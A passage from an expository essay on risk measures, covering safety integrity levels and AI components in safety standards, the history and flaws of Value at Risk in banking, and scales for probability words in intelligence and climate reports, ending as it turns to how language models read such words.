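His most serious complaint was that people took the label as proof of safety. He cites Hamilton and Rees, who warn against concluding that a system must be SIL 3 because its developers followed the SIL 3 process. Following the process produces evidence that someone still has to assess, and even after assessment that evidence rarely proves that the system meets the target. IEC's rule on claiming the target comes close to permitting this bad argument, although the standard requires independent assessment.

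Lundteigen defends the levels on practical grounds, because engineers cannot work out from a failure probability which programming language to use or how much documentation to write, and the probability omits some kinds of failure. Redmill would have agreed that the levels are convenient, but he argued that engineers could do without them, since anyone who has done the analysis needed to derive a SIL already has the information to choose suitable methods directly. That argument applies best to the people who did the analysis. The valve manufacturer needs a shorter instruction because it did not take part in the analysis.

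The levels also fit awkwardly with ALARP because of a timing problem that Redmill identified. An owner chooses a SIL early, from a tolerable level of risk, but can only find out what is reasonably practicable after comparing designs and their costs. If a second shutdown valve turns out to be cheap, a British owner may have to fit it even though the original design met SIL 3. Edinburgh's lecture warns that some methods of choosing a SIL are unsuitable when the owner must demonstrate ALARP, but avoiding those methods does not solve the timing problem.

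### Letters for cars

Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Their standard, ISO 26262, bases the level on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver could avoid harm. The last factor resembles the motor industry's 1994 guideline. ISO 26262 also lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements on sufficiently independent parts, so the idea that levels can be added is closer to the truth for cars than for chemical plants. Engineers cannot convert an ASIL into a SIL just by replacing the letter with a number.

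### Components that learn from data

A learned component, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians, fits the scheme badly. In Lundteigen's view, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. A neural network's specification is only implicit in its training data, and engineers cannot review the network line by line as they would ordinary code. It may also behave unexpectedly in situations the data did not cover. The capability levels that AI companies assign to their models do not solve this problem, because they describe what a model could do rather than how often a safety function fails.

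The first joint guidance was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), a technical report published in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 uses the report's three classes of AI technology. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, so IEC 61508 alone would apply to that software. For class II, the standards leave gaps that additional methods can close, so the software would also have to meet requirements from a new specification, TS 22440. Nobody has identified an adequate set of methods for class III, so engineers could apply a SIL only to the hardware that runs the software. A "SIL 3" computer might then run a neural network that has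 no SIL, and people could misunderstand the computer's label in the same way as the SIL 3 pump's.

The new specification, TS 22440, lags behind the standard that will rely on it. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed only in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and in July Lundteigen still described the work as in progress. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) found it interesting that experts were standardising AI safety while still debating what AI is. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, expects that engineers who use AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but that they might one day have to justify not using it.

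*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) criticises how the guidance in TR 5469 represents the structure and behaviour of learned components. It considers how to verify these components for safety-critical use an open question.

Carmakers have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that it adapts two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 deals with faults, while ISO 21448 deals with equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera in fog. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable targets for the AI component. No one has yet done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand control back to the driver on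 request. Their engineers therefore have no equivalent of the reactor example's 1 in 2,000 from which to read off a level.

For now, engineers can avoid assigning a level to the learned component by putting a conventional safety function around it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects when an AI component has failed without warning and puts the system into a safe state. Engineers then base their ISO 26262 safety case largely on the monitor, which they can verify. A chemical plant could similarly let a neural network adjust a reactor while a separate SIL 3 function shuts the reactor down if the pressure gets too high. This is harder in a car. An engineer can specify a pressure limit, but a monitor for a pedestrian detector has to recognise that the detector has missed someone, and stopping suddenly on a motorway may itself be dangerous.

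## Value at Risk in banking

If a bank's one-day 99% Value at Risk (VaR) is £5 million, it can expect to lose more than £5 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks fix the probability first and then work out the loss, whereas engineers choosing a safety integrity level start with a particular accident and work out how often the equipment may fail.

### The 4:15 report

Value at Risk (VaR) was in use before it had that name. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) traces it back to 1922, when the New York Stock Exchange made member firms hold capital equal to 10% of their own investments and the money customers owed them. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to base its own capital percentages on past price movements, so that each firm would hold enough to cover, with 95% confidence, what it might lose in the 30 days it would take to liquidate the firm.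 The SEC called these percentages "haircuts", but they amounted to a one-month 95% VaR.

Banks soon had their own reasons to want such a figure. By the late 1980s a large bank traded currencies, bonds, oil and many kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another price). Each trading desk measured risk in its own way. The oil desk knew what it would lose if oil fell by a dollar a barrel, and the currency desk knew what it would lose if the yen moved, but adding the two figures would have been meaningless.

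J.P. Morgan built a system that could combine them. Every day its trading units reported by email how sensitive their positions were to several hundred prices and rates, and the system used past volatilities and correlations to estimate the risk of the whole portfolio. From 1990 the VaR figures went into a report for the treasury meeting at 4:15 each afternoon, and then to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. The bank also replaced a cumbersome set of limits on the size of positions with limits on VaR.

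The name took longer to settle. Other firms used "dollars-at-risk", "capital-at-risk" or "earnings-at-risk", and one software company sold its version as "money-at-risk". Holton thinks "value" may have won because it was vague. "Dollars" did not suit firms outside America, and "capital" suggested only one of the measure's uses. The first publication to use "value-at-risk" may have been a 1993 report on derivatives by the Group of Thirty, a club of senior bankers, regulators and academics. Weatherstone had led the study.

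That year Till Guldimann, one of the system's architects, arranged a demonstration at a conference for J.P. Morgan's clients, and some of them asked to buy the system. The bank was not a software company, so in October 1994 it gave the method away under the name RiskMetrics. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the first release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and free data on roughly twenty markets. J.P. Morgan spun the group off in 1998, and by 2001 the group had distributed about 100,000 printed copies of the document in its various versions. The group named its first software product FourFifteen.

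Holton does not consider RiskMetrics a technical breakthrough. Kenneth Garbade of Bankers Trust had described more sophisticated measures in 1986 and 1987, but his papers went only to the bank's clients and attracted little attention. RiskMetrics was free, came with a publicity campaign, and appeared in a year when several companies and a California county announced huge losses on derivatives and other trades.

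### What the number means

Let L be the loss on a portfolio over the chosen period, assuming that nobody trades in the meantime. Then:

99% VaR = the smallest amount x for which the probability that L exceeds x is at most 1%

For a 95% VaR, replace 1% with 5%.

Suppose a portfolio is worth £100 million and its daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily return, is 1%. Assume also that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average.

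one-day standard deviation = 1% × £100 million = £1 million

one-day 99% VaR = 2.33 × £1 million = £2.33 million

ten-day 99% VaR = √10 × £2.33 million ≈ £7.4 million

The last line multiplies by the square root of ten rather than ten because good and bad days partly cancel out if the days are independent.

In a year of 250 trading days, this portfolio should lose more than £2.33 million on two or three days. *Value at Risk (A)* (Glasserman, 1999) quotes a Goldman Sachs report that describes the firm's VaR as "a regularly occurring event with which we should be comfortable" and warns against the easy mistake of treating it as the worst case.

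Goldman Sachs set VaR at the loss it expected to exceed about one day a year, while Chase set it at the loss it expected to exceed one day in a hundred. For the portfolio above, Goldman's convention gives £2.65 million and Chase's gives £2.33 million, though the risk is the same. Anyone who receives a VaR figure therefore needs to know its period and probability.

Even a shared method may not produce consistent VaR figures. Marshall and Siegel gave the same portfolios and market data to eleven software vendors that had implemented the RiskMetrics method, and asked for a one-day 95% VaR. The answers should have been identical, but Holton reports that their standard deviation was 1% of the median for foreign exchange forwards, 17% for bonds and 21% for interest rate swaps. Holton thinks proper checking of the software can fix such problems. An earlier critic, Tanya Beder, had obtained sixteen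 inconsistent VaR figures for each of three portfolios, but this was weaker evidence because much of the spread came from varying the period and the probability.

People also confused VaR, the measure, with RiskMetrics, a method of calculating it. *Return to RiskMetrics* objects to critics who attacked RiskMetrics by showing that VaR was a bad measure of risk, or who attacked VaR because the original RiskMetrics method handled options badly. One can calculate VaR without assuming a normal distribution, for example by applying the past year's price changes to today's portfolio.

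### Three times VaR

In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed that banks hold capital against market risk according to a fixed formula. Banks complained that this was a step backwards, since many of them already had better models. The Committee gave way in 1995 and let them use their own models if supervisors approved. It adopted the rule in 1996, and it took effect in 1998. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) requires a ten-day 99% VaR, calculated daily from at least a year of data, and sets capital as follows:

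capital = yesterday's VaR, or 3 × average VaR over the past 60 business days, whichever is higher

If the £100 million portfolio stays the same for 60 days, the bank must hold 3 × £7.37 million, or about £22.1 million.

Banks thought a factor of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor at all. The Committee replied that real markets produce extreme moves more often than a normal distribution implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that a figure based on end-of-day positions misses trading during the day. It also wanted a cushion against losses that build up over a long bad period.

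The Basel Committee (1996) estimated from the portfolios of several major banks that, even with the factor, the models approach would generally produce a lower charge than the standard formula. The Committee welcomed this result because it wanted banks to have a reason to develop good models.

### Checking the model against 250 days

A bank that chooses its own model has a reason to choose one that produces a low VaR. The Committee addressed this by requiring backtesting, in which the bank compares each day's VaR with that day's gain or loss. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. The test uses one-day VaR because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

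An accurate 99% model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital for the £100 million portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | £22.1 million |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.4 | £25.1 million |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.5 | £25.8 million |
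| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | £26.9 million |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | £27.6 million |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | £28.4 million |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | £29.5 million |

The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring a poor model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers only 98% of outcomes. Under a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier has to rise from 3 to about 3.4.

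The yellow zone exists because 250 days are too few to tell a good model from a bad one. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions. A model that covers only 98% of outcomes has a 43.9% chance of producing four or fewer and staying in the green zone. An accurate model would reach the red zone only about 0.03% of the time, so there is much less doubt about a model that lands there.

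In the yellow zone, the bank has to prove that its model is sound, much as a British employer has to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. The supervisor may waive the increase if, for example, unexpected volatility caused the exceptions. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic, and the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model.

The multiplier depends only on the number of exceptions. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR by £10,000 on four occasions gets the same multiplier as one whose losses exceed it by £100 million on four occasions, although the Committee tells supervisors to treat the larger losses more seriously.

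### Too high, then far too low

For years banks' VaR figures were mostly too cautious. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien studied six large American banks from 1998 to early 2000 and found that most had fewer exceptions than a 99% VaR implies. The exceptions clustered in the turmoil after Russia's default in August 1998. A simple statistical model, fitted only to each bank's past profits and losses, did about as well as the banks' elaborate systems.

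Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang found an even more lopsided record at the six largest Canadian banks. Over a combined 7,354 trading days, the banks should have had about 74 exceptions but had only two. The researchers attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to banks underestimating how far gains in one business offset losses in another.

During the financial crisis, UBS reported 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008, when two or three a year would have been normal. A model based on the calm markets of the preceding years was unlikely to predict such losses. Backtesting detected the failure only after the bank had lost the money, and even the maximum multiplier raised the capital charge by just a third.

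These records suggest that VaR measured ordinary trading risk cautiously and failed when banks most needed the capital. In *What are risk models good for?*, Danielsson accepts VaR for one use, comparing similar traders from day to day. If three people trade the same things and one trader's VaR jumps, the risk manager should find out why. Danielsson thinks such models have little or nothing to offer for extreme losses.

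### Did accuracy matter?

*Building a Boundary Object* (Millo and Mackenzie, 2007) may explain why the models became popular even if they were this unreliable. It argues that financial risk management succeeded mainly because it helped people communicate and organise their work, and less because it was accurate. Its evidence is the history of the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, in the Chicago options market from the 1970s to the 1990s. Options are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a set price.

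At first, individual traders used the formula. From 1975 Fischer Black, one of its inventors, sold them sheets of calculated prices to carry around the trading floor. As firms grew, they had dozens of traders in several cities whose orders could undermine each other. The firms began to use the formula to simulate how a whole portfolio would fare if the market moved by, say, 10%, which let everyone plan from the same estimates.

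The clearing house, which guarantees that both sides of a trade get paid, then adopted the same approach to decide how large a deposit each trader had to leave with it. Traders still argued with the clearing house about how risky particular positions were, but they now agreed on how to measure the risk. This is why Millo and MacKenzie call the method a boundary object, something that groups with different aims can all use.

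In the crash of October 1987 the models failed badly, and some systems valued options to buy a share at more than the share itself. The SEC nevertheless approved a system based on the formula in 1994 for use under its capital rules. "So the model is always wrong!" one SEC official said, meaning that it would never provide enough capital for a crisis, though the official still considered it good for everyday business. *The usefulness of inaccurate models* (2010), a later article on the same history, concludes that the models' practical usefulness overshadowed their failure in the crash.

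Millo and Mackenzie mention VaR only in passing, noting that it later incorporated the idea of simulating market scenarios. They caution that their case alone cannot show whether other risk systems spread in the same way.

VaR's history partly fits this argument. The 4:15 report let a chairman compare the risk of oil and yen positions, and the same figure could be used for traders' limits, boards' summaries and supervisors' capital requirements. RiskMetrics spread widely even though better methods already existed. Nassim Taleb, a former trader and fierce critic of VaR, complained that it let people who had never been exposed to market risk express an opinion on it, which is also what the bank's chairman wanted from the report. Holton suspects that some of the hostility to VaR came from traders who resented being overseen.

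VaR fits this account less well in two ways. Banks had a financial reason to adopt it once the Basel rule offered them lower capital charges, so its spread after 1996 is weak evidence of how well it helped people communicate. Supervisors also cared about accuracy, since they included a test of it in the rule and eventually replaced the measure. Even in the options case, the SEC compared the new system with the old one before approving it and found that it predicted daily gains and losses better, at least in calm markets. It seems that a model first had to be more accurate than whatever it replaced, and after that its convenience mattered more.

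### Two bonds

Even a perfect model would not fix the most serious fault in VaR. Suppose a bond costs £1 million and has a 4% chance of defaulting over the next year, and the holder loses everything if it does. If we ignore interest, the bond's 95% VaR is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 5%.

Now take two such bonds whose defaults are independent.

chance that neither defaults = 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%

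chance that exactly one defaults = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68%

chance that both default = 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%

The chance of losing at least £1 million is now 7.84%. This is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is £1 million, even though each portfolio has a VaR of zero on its own.

An investor with £2 million could put it all into one issuer's bonds and report a VaR of zero, or split it between two issuers and report a VaR of £1 million. Splitting the money is safer by ordinary standards because it cuts the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%, but a manager who relied on VaR would judge it riskier and forbid it first.

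In 1999 the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed that a sound measure of risk should never give a combined portfolio a higher figure than the sum of the figures for its parts. VaR meets this condition when returns are normally distributed, but can fail to meet it for loans, options and anything else with a small chance of a large loss. A bank that adds up its desks' VaR figures may therefore get a total lower than the bank's actual VaR.

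A trader with a VaR limit can exploit the same gap. The trader can sell insurance against an event that happens one day in 200 and collect the premiums without adding anything to a 99% VaR, however large the payout would be.

### J.P. Morgan changes its model

The best-known case of a misleading VaR occurred at J.P. Morgan itself. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, was trading credit derivatives in London so heavily that the whole bank exceeded its VaR limit. The office had been developing a new VaR model and pressed for quick approval. When the bank introduced the model at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which brought the bank back under its limit.

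A US Senate investigation later found that the derivatives portfolio had roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In April the bank reported the office's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million, without mentioning the new model. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

The bank's own inquiry found that staff had run the new model by copying data between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated volatility. No one has shown that the error was deliberate, but the people who wanted a lower number had little reason to look for it.

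Anyone who saw only the VaR would have thought the office had halved its risk. VaR is harder to pass on safely than it looks, because the period and probability printed beside the figure stay the same when the model changes.

### Selling at the same time

Some critics feared that VaR would make markets more dangerous if everyone used it. When prices become more volatile, every bank's VaR rises, and a bank close to its limit has to cut its positions. If its competitors hold similar positions and do the same, prices fall further and VaR rises again, even though each bank is acting sensibly on its own. Bob Litzenberger of Goldman Sachs described this danger in the 1990s.

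Holton was less worried because every currency trade has a buyer and a seller. VaR limits should therefore make speculators on both sides cut back, and their trades should tend to cancel out. By contrast, portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as they fall, had contributed to the 1987 crash because most investors in shares were on the same side.

That reply depends on banks holding different positions. In 2007 and 2008 many large banks held similar mortgage securities and found few buyers when they wanted to sell. But lenders were also withdrawing their money, which would have forced sales even without VaR, so it is hard to say how much the limits added to the selling.

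The Basel formula was probably not the main channel, because it uses a 60-day average of VaR. If a bank's VaR doubles overnight, the average and the capital charge rise by less than 2% the next day, whereas an internal limit on daily VaR takes effect at once. Danielsson argues that if the authorities use a signal as inaccurate as VaR to steer the whole financial system, they may amplify risk when they should be reducing it.

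### Expected shortfall

After the crisis, the Basel Committee first required banks to supplement VaR with a second figure, calculated from a year of market stress. It then decided to replace VaR in the capital formula with expected shortfall at a 97.5% cut-off, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The Committee issued the new rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in 2016 and revised them in 2019.

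The change of percentage keeps the two measures comparable, because for normal returns a 97.5% expected shortfall is almost the same as a 99% VaR. They differ more when extreme losses are more common. The table compares the £100 million portfolio under a normal distribution and under one with fatter tails but the same volatility (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| One-day figure | Normal | Fat tails |
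|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | £2.33 million | £2.62 million |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | £2.34 million | £2.91 million |
| Loss exceeded one day in 1,000 | £3.09 million | £5.90 million |

Expected shortfall rises by 24% and VaR by about 13%, though neither comes close to the near doubling of the one-in-a-thousand loss.

Expected shortfall also correctly reflects the benefit of diversifying across the two bonds. For one bond, the worst 5% of cases include the 4% in which it defaults, so the average loss is 0.04 × £1 million ÷ 0.05, or £800,000. For the pair it is about £1.03 million, well below the £1.6 million total of the two bonds' separate figures.

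The new measure is harder to check. A supervisor can test VaR by counting exceptions, but testing an average of rare losses also requires their sizes, and there are few such losses to test against. The Basel Committee therefore kept VaR for backtesting. A trading desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions to a 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to a 97.5% VaR. Like the 1996 framework, the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* discusses which profits and losses to compare with the model.

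Ten years after the Committee published the rules, they still do not apply to many large banks. The EU has postponed them twice, and they are now due to apply there from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, published on 4 June 2026, announced that a temporary multiplier would reduce their effect on capital requirements for three years if the European Parliament and the Council did not object. AFME (2026), which lobbies for banks, welcomed the measure, which it said "effectively offsets" the increases in those requirements.

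The Commission is already working on permanent changes. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that dealers want the rules to give them more credit for diversification across asset types. In Britain, the consultancy iason (2026) expects the standard formula to apply in 2027 and internal models in 2028. The American proposal of March 2026 sets no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

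Many banks may never use expected shortfall for capital, because it applies only to those that choose internal models over a standard formula with fixed risk weights. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that UBS and the Bank of Montreal, which are already under the new rules, both chose the formula. Risk managers expect the planned reforms to increase the use of models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). In the 1990s, by contrast, banks fought for the right to replace the Committee's formula with their own calculations.

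## Words for probability in intelligence, climate science and language models

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists usually report probabilities in words such as "likely" or "almost certain". A bank that reports its Value at Risk states the probability as a number, but a reader told that an event is "likely" has to supply the number. Several institutions have therefore published tables that give each word a range of probabilities.

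### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent had worked on the estimate at the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a few days after it was issued, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

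Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. One said about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on the others.

The phrase had let people with opposite views sign the same document, as a boundary object might. But the planners needed to know how seriously to prepare for a war, and the board had not agreed on that.

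Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and kept only five grades.

| Kent's term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
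| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent deliberately left out "possible". He wanted to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and for which analysts could give no odds, so that it would prompt the reader to make contingency plans. He wanted analysts to stop writing "serious possibility" and "just possible". He knew that in ordinary speech "possible" often meant a low probability, and that interpreters of aerial photographs used it for roughly what he called "probable".

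Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave language a false precision, and that many readers would ignore the definitions however carefully analysts followed them. Kent admitted that many readers would ignore them, and deplored it. He also had no way to enforce the chart. If the director of the CIA wrote a revision during the final meeting, nobody was going to tell him that his phrase was not allowed.

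The CIA's editors later wrote, in introducing Kent's article, that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". A survey published alongside it, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. The NSA had its own code for a time. *Write Right* (2005), a column for its staff who report on intercepted communications, confirmed a reader's memory that "possible" had once meant about 20% and "probable" about 80%.

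### Three official scales

The idea came back after two intelligence failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. The resulting directive dates from 2007. Its replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, contains a table of probability words. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies.)

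The UK government sets out its own "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, uses a third scale, from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
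| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| **Likely: 55–80%** | **Likely: 55–75%** | **Likely: 66–100%** |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
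| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American intelligence scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale for climate science. A 60% chance is "likely" on both intelligence scales but not on the IPCC's.

The IPCC's ranges also overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so an IPCC author who writes "likely" rules out only probabilities below about 66%, whereas an American analyst who uses the same word also rules out higher ones such as 90%. The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 77% has to round it.

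The British term "realistic possibility" is the sort of phrase Kent wanted to ban, and its meaning has changed. On an earlier Defence Intelligence scale, it meant 25% to 50%. Someone who learned that scale may still take the term to include 30%, which is "unlikely" on the current yardstick. British assessments include a copy of the yardstick, which should help readers who look at it.

All three institutions separate probability from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. One can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. The IPCC used to define its confidence levels by numbers as well, but Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped those numbers and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

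A probability word doesn't prescribe an action, unlike "SIL 3", which specifies the methods a supplier should use, so two governments can understand the same word alike and still make different decisions. A 30% chance of an invasion may be a good reason to move troops, but Kent worried that calling it "improbable" would make it sound negligible.

American agencies must train analysts in the standards every year and review samples of their work. ODNI reports findings to Congress, and an ombuds handles complaints about how analysts apply the standards. In Britain, PHIA, the office responsible for analysts' professional standards, tells them to use the yardstick and to explain any other probability wording. How closely analysts follow these rules is harder to know. A former American analyst, in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls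 writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used the official framework. The analyst considers seven grades too many and proposes four. This is one person's recollection, but the directive's table does require fine distinctions.

The IPCC has had similar trouble. Janzwood notes criticism in *Confident, likely, or both?* that authors applied the IPCC's uncertainty framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report, and that the differences between its scales of evidence, confidence and likelihood remained unclear.

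People can easily copy a probability word into another document without the caveats around it. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how another country might divide up a nuclear stockpile that did not yet exist. In case the tables were separated from the text, the office printed a warning in red across them not to use them without the full caveats.

### How people read the IPCC's words

The IPCC publishes its table in every report, but few readers interpret the words as the table defines them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with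 the sentence. One group received no definitions, while another saw the official table first and could reopen it at any time.

The table below gives the share of people in each group whose whole range, from lowest to highest value, lay within the official one.

| Term | No definitions | Official table one click away |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 7.7% | 16.4% |
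| Unlikely (below 33%) | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The test was strict, since an answer of "85% to 95%" for "very likely" counted as only partly consistent. But people's best estimates also often fell outside the official range, again towards 50%. Many people also did not keep the terms in order of probability.

The wording of the sentences may have made the task harder. The researchers reworded four of them to get enough negative terms, and some became double negatives, such as one about how "unlikely" it was that there had "not been significant anthropogenic warming". But double negatives cannot explain the results for "very likely", because those sentences were straightforward and people did just as badly.

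Budescu, Por and colleagues then repeated the test abroad. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* reports almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. In half the design, the numbers were in a separate table, as is the IPCC's practice. In the other half, they appeared beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, gives the percentage of best estimates that agreed with the guidelines.

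| Term | Separate table | Numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Printing the numbers raised overall agreement from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. It roughly doubled agreement for the two extreme terms and made the terms' meanings more alike across languages.

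Even with the range printed in front of them, most people gave an estimate outside it. It seems unlikely that they had all misread "greater than 90%". One of the researchers, quoted by FERN, thought that people let their opinions colour their perceptions. A reader who doubts a claim about heat waves may answer with their own view rather than the one in the text. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may also adjust their interpretation of a probability word according to how serious the consequences seem. Better definitions would not remove either effect.

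### Fitting the definitions to the readers

An institution could also change its definitions to match what people already mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tried this with the international data in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For each term on its own, 331 to 352 Americans had given the lowest, highest and best probability. The researchers turned each person's answers into a curve showing how well the term fitted each probability. They then averaged the curves for each term across people and set the boundary between neighbouring terms where their average curves crossed.

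| Term | IPCC | Ranges from readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

They then checked both sets of ranges against British and Australian readers' estimates. The IPCC's ranges contained 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones. The new ranges contained 50% and 45%, even though these readers had been given the IPCC's table.

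Part of the improvement is probably mechanical, since the new range for "very likely" is more than twice as wide as the old one and more answers will fall within it. The new definitions would also let a scientist call an outcome with a 45% chance "likely", even though it is more likely not to happen. That may be how people talk, but it would be a strange rule for a scientific report.

Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, matched eight terms that the American and British scales then used. They tested the resulting ranges on 27 British analysts and again found that these ranges matched the analysts' understanding of the terms better than the official ones did. The samples were small, and analysts may not read the words as ministers do. Ho and colleagues also noted that the American and British scales of the time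 differed on every phrase, although the two countries are close allies.

British officials now say that academic research informed the yardstick and that its ranges match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. They still prefer words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for a judgment that rarely rests on quantitative data. Budescu proposes that IPCC authors print a range beside the word every time, which they could narrow when the evidence allowed, as in "likely (65%–75%)". He would also stop the ranges for different words from overlapping.

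Numbers also make it easier to catch mistakes. Ho and colleagues suggest this as one reason why people avoid them.

### The same words put to language models

Language models learned these words from text written by people who disagreed about their meaning. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, ten times per expression, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the averages with those from an older review by Mosteller and Youtz that pooled 20 studies of people.

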